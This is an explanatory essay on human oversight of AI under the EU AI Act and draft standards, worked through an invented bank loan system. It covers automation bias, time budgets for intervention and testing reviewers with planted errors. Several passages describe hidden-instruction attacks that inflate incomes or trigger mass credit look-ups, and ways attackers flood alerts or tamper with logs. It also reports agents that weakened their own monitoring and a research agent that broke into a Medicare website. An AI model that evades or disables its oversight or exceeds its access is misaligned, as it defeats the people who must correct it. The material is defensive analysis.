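Retrospective review is the cheapest of these measures and works well when the bank can correct mistakes afterwards. Alerts let people concentrate on a few suspicious cases, but they catch only problems that someone foresaw and wrote a rule for. Continuous monitoring can reveal problems that nobody foresaw, but it requires a person to watch a screen where nothing happens for most of the day.

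Clause 5.7 has headings for the functional requirements of four interventions: disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. The ordinary meanings of these terms imply that each needs different software. A reviewer who disregards a recommendation decides as if it didn't exist, so the system must let the reviewer continue without accepting it. Overriding replaces the recommendation with the reviewer's decision, which every later program has to use. Reversing undoes something that has already taken effect, so the bank needs a record of what came before. The bank can withdraw a rejection letter, but it can rarely recover money from a fraudster. Moving to a safe state affects the whole system, whereas the other interventions can apply to a single application.

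The bank should log these interventions separately. Suppose a reviewer disregards a recommendation to approve, investigates independently and also decides to approve. If the log records only that the reviewer and the system agreed, the bank will overestimate how often people find the recommendations useful.

Clause 5.2.5 is headed "Overload and conflict", and an example with invented figures shows why overload matters. The four reviewers have 32 working hours a day between them for 1,000 applications. If the system raises 60 alerts a day and each takes 15 minutes to investigate, the alerts take up 15 hours, leaving just over a minute for each of the other 940 applications. When two reviewers are on holiday, one hour is left, or less than four seconds per application.

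Reviewers can't oversee the system if they have only four seconds for each application. The bank should program the system to slow down automatically when the queue grows, so that applicants wait a day longer and reviewers don't have to rush. The bank also needs a rule for conflicting instructions, for example when one reviewer stops the system and another wants to restart it. The more cautious instruction could apply until a senior colleague decides.

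A provider may be tempted to leave human oversight to its customers. Clause 5.4 of the draft covers measures that deployers carry out and includes a heading on "limitations on residual risk", which suggests that the committee wants to limit how much risk a provider can pass on. If the bank buys a system whose manual only tells it to supervise the results, it should ask which functions the vendor has built for that purpose and how long each check takes.

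### A time budget for intervention

A reaction timeframe works like a budget. A person can prevent a harm only if

detection + notice + understanding + action < time until the harm is irreversible.

Detection ends when the software or a person spots a sign of trouble. Notice is the time from then until the warning reaches someone who can act on it. That person then has to understand the problem and carry out the right intervention.

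Suppose the bank introduces a fast loan that pays out ten minutes after approval. In one case, a hidden instruction has doubled the applicant's recorded income. In another, an instruction makes the system look up hundreds of strangers at the credit bureau and email their debts to the attacker within 30 seconds. All the figures are invented.

| Step | False income | Mass look-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 minutes | 2 seconds |
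| Notice | 1 minute | 10 seconds |
| Understanding | 4 minutes | 60 seconds |
| Action | 2 minutes | 8 seconds |
| Total | 9 minutes | 80 seconds |
| Time until the harm is irreversible | 10 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Margin | 1 minute | None: 50 seconds too late |

Oversight is barely possible in the false-income case. If nine minutes is only the average and the times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of two minutes, the reviewer will be too late in about 31 per cent of cases. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer takes the alert seriously, which automation bias makes less likely.

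The bank could speed up the reviewer's work by having the alert show the reported income of €5,200 next to monthly salary payments of €2,600. Understanding the problem might then take one minute instead of four. The average total time would fall to six minutes, and with the same variation the reviewer would be late in about 2 per cent of cases. The bank could also wait 14 minutes instead of ten before sending the money, which would reduce late interventions to about 1 per cent even if the reviewers got no faster.

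Better still, the alert could automatically hold the payment until a reviewer releases it. If the reviewer is slow, an honest applicant waits longer, but the bank doesn't lose €8,000. The bank should use such a hold wherever a delay does little harm, though it would be a poor choice for an insulin pump because a delay could harm the patient.

A person cannot intervene fast enough to stop the mass look-ups, however good the alarm. Even if detection, notice and action were instant, understanding the problem would take 60 seconds, twice the time available. Software outside the model therefore has to block the look-ups and move the system to a safe state. A person can then examine the logs, decide whether the halt was justified and authorise a restart.

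People still decide in advance what the automatic stop should react to, and afterwards they check whether it reacted too often or too late. AESIA's guide states that the less a person can oversee a system, the more demanding its checks and governance have to be. For the bank, this would mean testing the automatic stop more thoroughly than a function that a person supervises directly.

The European draft has a heading for such cases, "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". Providers could abuse an exception like this by describing an expensive arrangement as infeasible. In the fast loan example, the bank can't reasonably claim that its reviewers have too little time, because it chose the ten minutes itself. An assessor should ask for measured times for each step and for evidence that the provider considered slowing the process down.

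The bank can also use the budget to estimate how many decisions it would have to re-examine after a fault. The system handles about two applications a minute, so a fault that affects every application and takes nine minutes to stop would affect about 19 decisions. If the bank discovered the same fault only in a weekly review, it could have 5,000 to re-examine. Retrospective review is acceptable for reversible harm only if the bank has enough staff to reverse the harm.

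### Protecting the controls

An attacker who can't deceive the reviewers may try to disable their controls. An intruder could suppress an alert, show a false income on the screen or disconnect the stop button. Someone outside the bank could submit hundreds of suspicious applications, triggering so many alerts that reviewers have only seconds for each case. Attackers can also use the controls for their own ends. A fraudster with a reviewer's password can override a rejection, and an extortionist who can press the stop button can halt the bank's lending.

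Access rights therefore have to cover the controls as well as the data. TS 8200 uses the term "span of control" for the set of control points that someone can use for a particular purpose. The bank could assign them like this:

| Control | Who can use it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Override a recommendation | Reviewers | Only for applications assigned to them |
| Stop new recommendations | Any reviewer | None |
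| Restart the system | Two senior employees together | They have found the cause |
| Change alert rules or the approval score | An administrator | A second person approves |
| Delete or edit logs | Nobody at the bank's lending department | Automatic deletion at the end of the retention period |

Stopping the system should be easier than restarting it. If a reviewer had to ask for permission to stop it, the request would use up some of the time available to act, whereas an unnecessary halt only causes a delay. The rule does make sabotage easier, because anyone who steals a reviewer's account could halt lending. The bank can limit the damage by keeping the fallback model ready and recording who stops the system.

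Logs are the main evidence of whether the controls worked. Under CEN's Part 1, providers must design logging so that deployers can monitor the system's operation. Part 1 lists changes in the system's security status among the possible events, and it also defines an expected change that doesn't occur as an event. So if a reviewer presses the stop button and the recommendations continue, the bank's log should show both the command and the system's failure to stop.

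The draft also says that if any harm the provider has identified is irreversible, the logs must be kept long enough to identify and attribute that harm. If the bank deletes its logs after 30 days, they can't help when it discovers after six months that someone had switched off an alert rule and fraudsters had taken advantage. But longer retention also means keeping more personal data, so the bank should log the decision and the rule that applied without copying the whole payslip.

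Part 1 has a heading for log protection (5.4.3), and the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 gives more detail. The draft requires organisations to identify what they need in order to protect the integrity and confidentiality of logs. They must also document what the system does when logging fails, for example because the memory is full. An attacker might cause such a failure by flooding the log before the real attack begins.

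The 2025 draft is weaker on tampering. Under it, logging "can" include checks that log data are accurate, complete and untampered with, but these checks are not required. A buyer who needs tamper-resistant logs should therefore require them in the contract.

In one common method, each log entry stores a hash of the previous entry, including the hash stored in that entry. If an intruder changes entry 400, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 401. The intruder could recalculate all the later hashes to hide the change, so the bank should regularly copy the latest hash to a separate system that the loan system's administrators can't edit. This method can't show that the system failed to record something, so the bank also has to compare the log with other records, such as the payments that left its accounts.

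The controls need to be separate from the system they control. TS 8200 treats a controllable AI system as two systems, one that performs the AI task and an external one that controls it. It defines an "out of control" state as an unsafe state in which a system can't receive or carry out feasible instructions. The causes it lists include interrupted communication, a lack of resources and security problems.

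The bank's stop button should therefore withdraw the permissions that the system needs to query the credit bureau and pass on recommendations, rather than send the language model a message asking it to stop. Such a message could arrive too late, and a hidden instruction could make the model ignore it. If the connection to the button fails, the permissions should expire automatically after a short time. The system would then halt unnecessarily during some network failures, but the bank can tolerate this because people and the fallback model can take over.

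Keeping oversight controls separate from the AI system is especially important for agents that can change files and settings. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them. An agent should have no permission to change its alert rules, logs or stop function, even if its task is to maintain the computers they run on. ISO/IEC 24970 allows logging components inside or outside the AI system, but an agent should have at least one complete log outside it.

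### Which standard secures the stop function

The draft cybersecurity standard prEN 18282 leaves both human oversight and conventional cybersecurity to other standards. An AI system's stop button is usually ordinary software, so the draft does not cover most attacks on it.

The oversight draft is the obvious place to look next, but it has no heading for such attacks either. Other documents cover parts of the problem:

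| Document | What it contributes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 | Measures against attacks specific to AI | Conventional attacks on the stop function |
| prEN 18229-3 | Functional requirements for interventions and the safe state | No heading on protecting these functions |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logs, with a heading on protecting them | Protects the record of a stop, not the stop itself |
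| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Separation, and security as a cause of lost control | No presumption of conformity with the AI Act |
| EN 304 223 | Access controls and minimal permissions | No presumption of conformity with the AI Act |

An agent that switches off its own monitoring is even harder to classify. Conventional security standards may not anticipate this weakness because it is specific to AI, but it also falls outside the cybersecurity draft's definition, as the Medicare breach does. The provider therefore has to address it through general risk management, and the people who do that work may assume that the security team already has.

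Conventional security rules can't identify which of a provider's hundreds of functions people will depend on in an emergency. The committee can fairly reply that engineers already know how to protect a button, and that repeating those rules in every AI standard would make the standards longer without making anyone safer. But a provider could follow a conventional security standard and still give the stop function no more protection than the page where reviewers choose their screen colours.

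CEN-CENELEC could close most of this gap with a short addition to the oversight draft. The general subclause that opens clause 5.7 could require providers to include every intervention function in their security risk analysis and to show that each one still works when an attacker, or the AI system itself, interferes with it. The cybersecurity draft could then refer to that requirement, so that neither team could leave the task to the other.

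Until then, the bank should name one person to be responsible for the stop function across both teams. That person could ask the red team to try to keep loans going out for ten minutes after a reviewer has pressed the stop button. The testers would have a reviewer's password in the first round and all the permissions of the loan system's own account in the second.

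## Checking whether people are in control

A red team can show that the Frankfurt bank's stop button works, but not that anyone would press it. A reviewer might trust the system too much, have too little time to check its recommendations, or worry about what a manager would say. Even if the bank's records included a written oversight procedure, training certificates for all four reviewers and a log with a reviewer's name next to every decision, they would look the same whether the reviewers caught every wrong recommendation or none.

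### A hundred seconds per application

After breaks and meetings, each reviewer has about seven hours a day left for applications. Together the four have 28 hours for 1,000 applications, or about 100 seconds per application. In that time a reviewer has to open the file, read the recommendation and its reasons, look at the payslip and decide.

Suppose 20 of each day's recommendations are wrong and the reviewers catch half of them. Ten wrong decisions get through every day, or 2,500 in a year of 250 working days, and the bank can truthfully say that a person approved each one.

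The rate at which reviewers agree with a system doesn't show whether they are in control. If the system is wrong 2 per cent of the time, reviewers who catch every error will agree with it in 98 per cent of cases, those who catch half in 99 per cent, and those who never look in all of them. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. That could reflect blind trust or a good system, and nobody can tell which without knowing how often the system was wrong.

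According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. Otherwise approval is largely a formality. Written rules can grant authority that reviewers don't have in practice, so an auditor who reads only the rules may wrongly conclude that people are in control. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and its advisers had the right to override it. But the European Union's TechDispatch reports that they had heavy workloads and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

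For a bank, the difference also matters under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions about people. In a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice asked whether a credit score had been decisive for the loan decision, even though a person at the lender could have decided otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) conclude in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a company can meet the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

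### Planting known errors

People who screen bags by X-ray already face this kind of test. Software inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments, then shows screeners whether they spotted each one. The bank could do the same with AESIA's forced error mode by planting invented applications with wrong recommendations.

Suppose the bank plants 50 errors over a month and the reviewers catch 30, or 60 per cent. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50), or about 0.07, so the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 46 to 74 per cent. The bank therefore can't yet claim that its reviewers catch more than half of the errors. More planted errors would narrow the range:

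| Errors planted | Errors caught | 95% interval | Real errors getting through each day, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 46–74% | 5.3–10.7 |
| 200 | 120 | 53–67% | 6.6–9.4 |
| 800 | 480 | 57–63% | 7.3–8.7 |

At 100 seconds each, 50 invented applications take less than an hour and a half of the reviewers' time a month, and 200 take about five and a half hours. Preparing convincing cases takes longer, but the bank can reuse the method every month. The bank should be careful about judging individual reviewers, because with only 12 or 13 planted errors each, a catch rate of 60 per cent has a margin of error of about 27 percentage points either way.

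Counting only the errors caught would reward a reviewer who overruled everything. If the reviewers catch ten of the 20 errors but also overrule 1 per cent of the 980 correct recommendations, they add about ten new errors, leaving the bank with about as many wrong decisions as it would have had without them. The bank therefore also has to plant correct recommendations that look odd, or have a senior colleague recheck a sample of the overrides.

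The timing of the test affects its result. Reviewers already encounter about 420 real errors a month, so spreading 50 planted ones across the month barely changes how often they encounter one. If the bank planted all 50 on one day, errors that day would be three and a half times as common as usual, and the reviewers would probably become more alert. Regular planting can also keep people attentive, so the measured rate may hold only while the bank continues the tests.

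A bank can plant only errors that it can imagine and for which it knows the right answer. When the system rejects a borderline applicant, nobody finds out whether that person would have repaid. The planted errors will therefore tend to be clearer than the real ones, so the true catch rate is probably lower than the measured one.

### How often people follow wrong advice

According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), automation bias leads people to make two kinds of mistake. They follow wrong advice, or they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, a loan reviewer might approve an applicant whose income the system has doubled because of a hidden instruction, or overlook a forged payslip because the system raised no alert.

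The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised this concern in 1983, when she pointed out that companies install automation because it does a job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* argues that people have less reason to stay attentive as the AI gets better, so a very accurate system could lead to worse joint decisions than a mediocre one. The paper bases this argument on a formal model and an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed 44 CVs.

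Recent experiments have found fairly low rates of automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, the advice improved performance overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases it led to an error that participants would probably not have made alone. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the United States Military Academy at West Point with one from the general public. Participants made their own identification before seeing the AI's advice. The rate of switching to a wrong answer on that advice was 3.9 per cent in the West Point sample and 9.0 per cent in the public sample.

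The bank shouldn't assume that its reviewers would do as well. The West Point experiment counted people who committed to an answer and then gave it up. A loan reviewer normally sees the recommendation before forming a view. The experiment also didn't measure how often people miss what the AI fails to flag.

Results also vary with who takes part and how much effort corrections take. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Many of the studies that found it used online workers, who are paid by the task and had no stake in questions such as whether a defendant would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent among specialists doing something close to their real work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked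 an AI's annotations. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer.

Even experts can fail to catch an AI system's errors. The European Union's TechDispatch cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong. The bank's reviewers have a stake in their work, but they get only 100 seconds for each review, and overruling the system takes longer than agreeing with it.

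### When overruling the system helps

The study closest to the bank's situation is *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. Some evaluators had little information about the applicants and others had a lot, and only some saw the algorithm's reasons. Joint decisions were better than those made by the people or the algorithm alone.

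The improvement came from a few well-chosen corrections. Tian Lu, one of the researchers, explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already very accurate and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. People did best when they overruled it after noticing that its reasons contradicted each other. Showing them the reasons hardly changed how often they disagreed, but it made their overrides more accurate. They turned away fewer qualified borrowers, without a significant rise in risky approvals.

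*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used records from a company that lends to small businesses. Loan officers improved the profit from the AI's recommendations more when they collected "soft" information, such as impressions that don't appear in the accounts, and less when they were mentally tired or distrusted algorithms in general. Profit is only a rough measure of good oversight, since wrongly rejecting an applicant costs the lender little. But the result suggests that the bank's reviewers need information beyond the figures the model has already used.

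Reviewers may also share the system's faults. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a discriminatory AI. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. EU Policy Lab (2024), part of the European Commission, reported that the participants largely ignored the AI's advice. Automation bias therefore hardly explains the problem, and training people to be sceptical of the AI would not have solved it.

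In an American hiring experiment, by contrast, participants' choices reflected the AI's bias. The bias fell by 13 per cent when participants first took a test of their own unconscious associations, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. A bank could try this cheaply, but Laux and Ruschemeier note that psychologists still dispute how well such tests predict behaviour.

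A visible human also reassures customers. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) describes a field experiment with a large European savings bank in which a banker had the final say over an AI's investment advice. The banker's involvement didn't lower the quality of the advice, and customers followed it more often than advice from the AI alone, especially for risky investments. This added trust is welcome if the banker really checks the advice, but otherwise the bank gains it through a safeguard that doesn't protect customers.

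### Workload, lost skills and explanations

The evidence on workload is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, although it may have made the resulting errors worse. The study found few cases of automation bias at all, so it could easily have missed an effect. Chen and Cheng's finding on mental fatigue, which comes from real loans, suggests that workload does matter. The bank can test for this among its own staff by comparing the share of planted errors they catch in the first and last hours of the day.

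Skill loss is harder to measure because it takes years. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to supervise an AI through practice, and that the AI now does the work that used to provide it. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it in a trial. In a well-documented case from aviation, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 and the autopilot disengaged. The pilots, who lacked adequate training in flying manually in such conditions, failed to correct a stall, and all 228 people on board died.

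The bank could keep its reviewers in practice by having each assess five applications a day without any recommendation. At ten minutes per application, this would take 200 of the team's 1,680 minutes and leave about 90 seconds for each of the other 980 applications. The bank would also learn how well the reviewers do alone, which it needs to know before relying on them when the system is down.

Explanations can improve or worsen people's decisions. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations lowered accuracy significantly when they came with explanations that were limited but easy to understand. *Trusting the Tool* cites research that may explain this result. It suggests that an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking the output easier than doing the whole task alone. For example, a reviewer who sees the extracted income next to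 the salary payments can check it within a few seconds, while "Approved because of stable income" only sounds sensible.

Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation also reduces over-reliance. With 100 seconds per application, the bank can't do this every time, but it could for large loans or applications with an alert. Training can help too if it includes examples of the system failing. Telling people that automation bias exists is easier, but there is much less reason to expect it to change what they do.

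### Checklists and experiments

An assessor can check whether the bank complies by using a checklist or running an experiment. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, treat these as two ends of a range. With a checklist, the assessor might confirm that reviewers have been trained and told about automation bias, and that a stop button exists. In an experiment, reviewers would use the system for a set time while the assessor counted the errors they noticed and corrected.

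The checklist is cheap and two assessors would usually agree on the result, but the bank could tick every item and still catch no errors. An experiment measures whether the bank catches errors, but it needs people who know how to design one, and its result may not apply after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when the checklist result is unclear.

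That would exempt a bank with perfect paperwork from the experiment, even though a bank with inattentive reviewers is likely to have perfect paperwork. It would be better to require a small test of every high-risk system that relies on human review and save the full experiment for systems that do badly. Langer and colleagues are right that a good study of different screen designs costs a lot, but planting 50 errors a month is a much smaller undertaking and would still expose a team that approves everything.

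Laux and Ruschemeier consider how a court could determine whether a reviewer relied too much on the machine. As far as they know, the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and violating Article 14 can lead to a large fine. But one bad decision can't prove this, because careful people also make mistakes. A court would need many decisions, and re-enacting them would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training material or check time stamps for signs of inattention.

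Time stamps can show that a reviewer approved files too quickly to have read them. If a reviewer approved 40 applications in two minutes, or three seconds each, a court doesn't need an expert to conclude that nobody read the payslips. But time stamps can't show that a slower reviewer was paying attention, since someone who spends 100 seconds on every file could still be reading email. Monthly results from planted errors would give a court far better evidence than time stamps, and the bank would have those results before anyone sued.

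The Act's wording is weak here, since it requires providers only to enable people to remain aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will respond with a notice in the manual. They argue that providers must find out whether their measures work, because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight. This reading is persuasive, since otherwise such a notice would be enough to comply.

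### Oversight and control

Part of the confusion comes from using one word for different activities. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) defines control as preventing failures, either by setting limits beforehand or by intervening while the system runs. It defines oversight as finding failures, correcting them or giving people an incentive to avoid future ones. Oversight can prevent harm only if it triggers some form of control.

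The AI Act uses "human oversight" to cover both control, which can prevent harm, and oversight, which reviews decisions afterwards. At the bank, software that blocks look-ups of strangers is control, and so is a reviewer who rejects a bad loan before the money is paid out. A weekly check of past rejections is oversight. Even an excellent weekly check comes too late for someone who has already lost a flat because the loan was rejected. A supplier who promises "human oversight" could mean any of these, so a buyer should ask whether the person acts before or after the harm.

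Manheim and Homewood also warn about people whose only job is to approve what a machine has decided. Such a person makes an automated process look supervised. To claim more, a company should describe each method, the risk it addresses and how it can fail. For the loan reviewers, the entry could look like this:

| Item to document | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| Method | A reviewer decides each application after seeing the recommendation |
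| Timing and type | While the system runs; human control |
| Risks addressed | Wrongful rejections, false incomes |
| Human involvement | Four reviewers, seven hours a day each |
| Conditions for it to work | About 100 seconds per application; payslip and salary payments on one screen |
| Ways it can fail | Automation bias, staff on holiday, errors that look normal |
| Review | 50 planted errors a month, and a new test whenever the screen changes |

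The line on conditions is the most useful because it shows the bank when the method stops working. If two reviewers go on holiday, the time per application falls to 50 seconds and the entry is no longer true. In an online post about the paper, Manheim says that developers who can't explain their supervision in detail don't have oversight.

### Why the standards are unsettled

A committee can easily require a stop button, but requirements for the person who would use it have proved much harder to write, partly because that person's performance depends on the staff and the workplace as well as the product. Laux and Ruschemeier list tiredness, conscientiousness, training, workload and accountability among the causes of automation bias. A provider controls the screen and the instructions but not how many reviewers its customer employs. The European system of harmonised standards adds to the difficulty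 because the Commission's checklist discourages requirements about a company's resources, which include reviewers' time.

Other safety fields have dealt with the same difficulty without assuming that all operators are alike. They restrict the conditions in which people work with the machine or measure how well people do. Aviation authorities specify the altitude, speed and weather in which pilots may use automatic flight guidance. Infusion pumps have limits on dose and flow rate, and X-ray screeners are tested with planted threats. A provider of loan software could likewise test its product with typical reviewers and state that the result holds when reviewers have at least 100 seconds per application and receive no more than 15 alerts each a day. The deployer would have to stay within those limits or run its own test.

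Manheim and Homewood point out that human error and alert fatigue still cause failures in aviation and medicine, despite the rules. Pilots do one job, hold licences and work in an industry that investigates its accidents, whereas Article 14 covers exam marking, border control and credit scoring, where a wrongly refused loan isn't investigated the way a plane crash is. Aviation shows that a committee can standardise human factors for one job at a time, but it offers much less support for a single standard covering every high-risk system. The detailed limits will probably have to come from standards for particular sectors.

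A second obstacle is that no authority has said what share of errors people must catch for oversight to count as "effective". Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass, especially if a company may justify it afterwards as the best one possible. A standard could still prescribe how to measure oversight without fixing the required result. It could require the deployer to set a minimum catch rate before the test, plant enough errors to check whether people meet it, and report the interval. If the bank had promised 50 per cent, catching 30 of 50 planted errors would not be enough to show that it had met that rate, but catching 120 of 200 would.

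The European Union's TechDispatch calls for standard metrics of this kind. It examines common assumptions, such as that systems hand over to people in unusual situations, that operators have the authority to decide, and that a person can make up for a faulty system. It concludes that many of these assumptions are unsupported. An assessor could test most of them. For example, to test whether operators have the authority to decide, the assessor could ask for the last 20 overrides and find out what happened to the reviewers who made them.

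Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. This would keep a standard up to date and cover other problems, such as people's unwillingness to trust an algorithm even when it is right. But with nine studies on one side and four on the other, a provider and an assessor could each find research to support their view. Such a reference would work better alongside a compulsory test than in place of one.

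How much risk is acceptable is a political question. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that the AI Act combines product safety law, which accepts a certain level of risk, with fundamental rights law, which seeks the greatest protection that is proportionate. They give the example of a hiring system whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80 per cent of the highest group's. If three of ten women and four of ten men get an interview, the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the system fails the provider's own standard. The employer may still consider the process fair, and a court applying discrimination law needn't agree with either of them.

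As with forbidden uses, a committee's engineers have no mandate to decide whether ten wrong loan decisions a day are too many, so a standard can reasonably leave the number out. The bank then chooses the number, and because it pays for the reviewers, it saves money by allowing more errors. Disagreement about acceptable risk explains why there is no pass mark, but not why there is no obligation to measure errors. A standard could at least require the bank to report its error figures to the supervisory authority, with wrongful rejections separate from bad loans, so that someone accountable to the public could object.

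The last explanation is that systems now act faster, and in greater numbers, than people can follow. Speed and volume are separate problems. If the bank's system handled 100,000 applications a day, its four reviewers would have one second for each, but the bank could restore the 100 seconds if it paid for 400 reviewers. No number of reviewers could stop the system from sending out details of hundreds of strangers' debts in 30 seconds, as in the earlier example.

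Reviewing a sample doesn't make up for the shortage of reviewers. If the four reviewers checked 1,000 of the 100,000 decisions and caught half of the 20 errors among them, 1,990 of the day's 2,000 errors would remain. The sample would give the bank a useful rough estimate of how often its system is wrong, but almost every affected applicant would still have the wrong decision. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, the bank would have oversight but very little control.

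Work by AI agents raises both problems. Manheim and Homewood doubt that anyone can meaningfully supervise an AI's changes to complex software in real time, because even its developers often don't understand the effects of such changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no research on how human reviewers could keep up when AI agents write the code and run the experiments for entire research projects. It also found no documented case of a leading AI company using "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) in its products.

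The usual reply, made in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, is that people needn't check every action, because they can limit what a system may do, require separate approval for the few actions with serious consequences and use software to monitor the rest. This is convincing for the loan system, where the bank knows which actions are dangerous. It is less convincing for an agent with a broad task, because someone has to foresee the dangerous actions to restrict them. OpenAI did not foresee that its research agent would break into a Medicare website.

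Of these explanations, only speed limits what a standard can require of people. The others make the work slower and the result less uniform, but a test could still be compulsory. Where a system is too fast for anyone to intervene, the standard should require the provider to disclose this and should not let the provider count a human reviewer as a safeguard.

### The Manchester Compact

Governments have started to demand human control of AI, but no one has settled how to check for it. On 30 November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that people must always keep control over AI systems. He wants to conclude a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for the compact. AI should do what people want, and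 they should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and is kept from bad actors.

The government's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. That will be difficult, because the institute itself has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) adds that the plan needs the support of the United States and China.

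General wording makes it easier to get governments to sign, but they may not be agreeing to the same thing. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026) compared online communities that discuss AI agents and found that "human control" had no shared meaning. People who put agents to work meant restricting what an agent can do, while more socially oriented communities were concerned with legitimacy, identity and accountability. Governments could differ just as widely. One might mean a loan officer with an override button, another an engineer who can halt a training run, and a third a minister who can close a data centre. The institute's standards would have to specify who must be able to step in, how quickly, and what test would show that they can.
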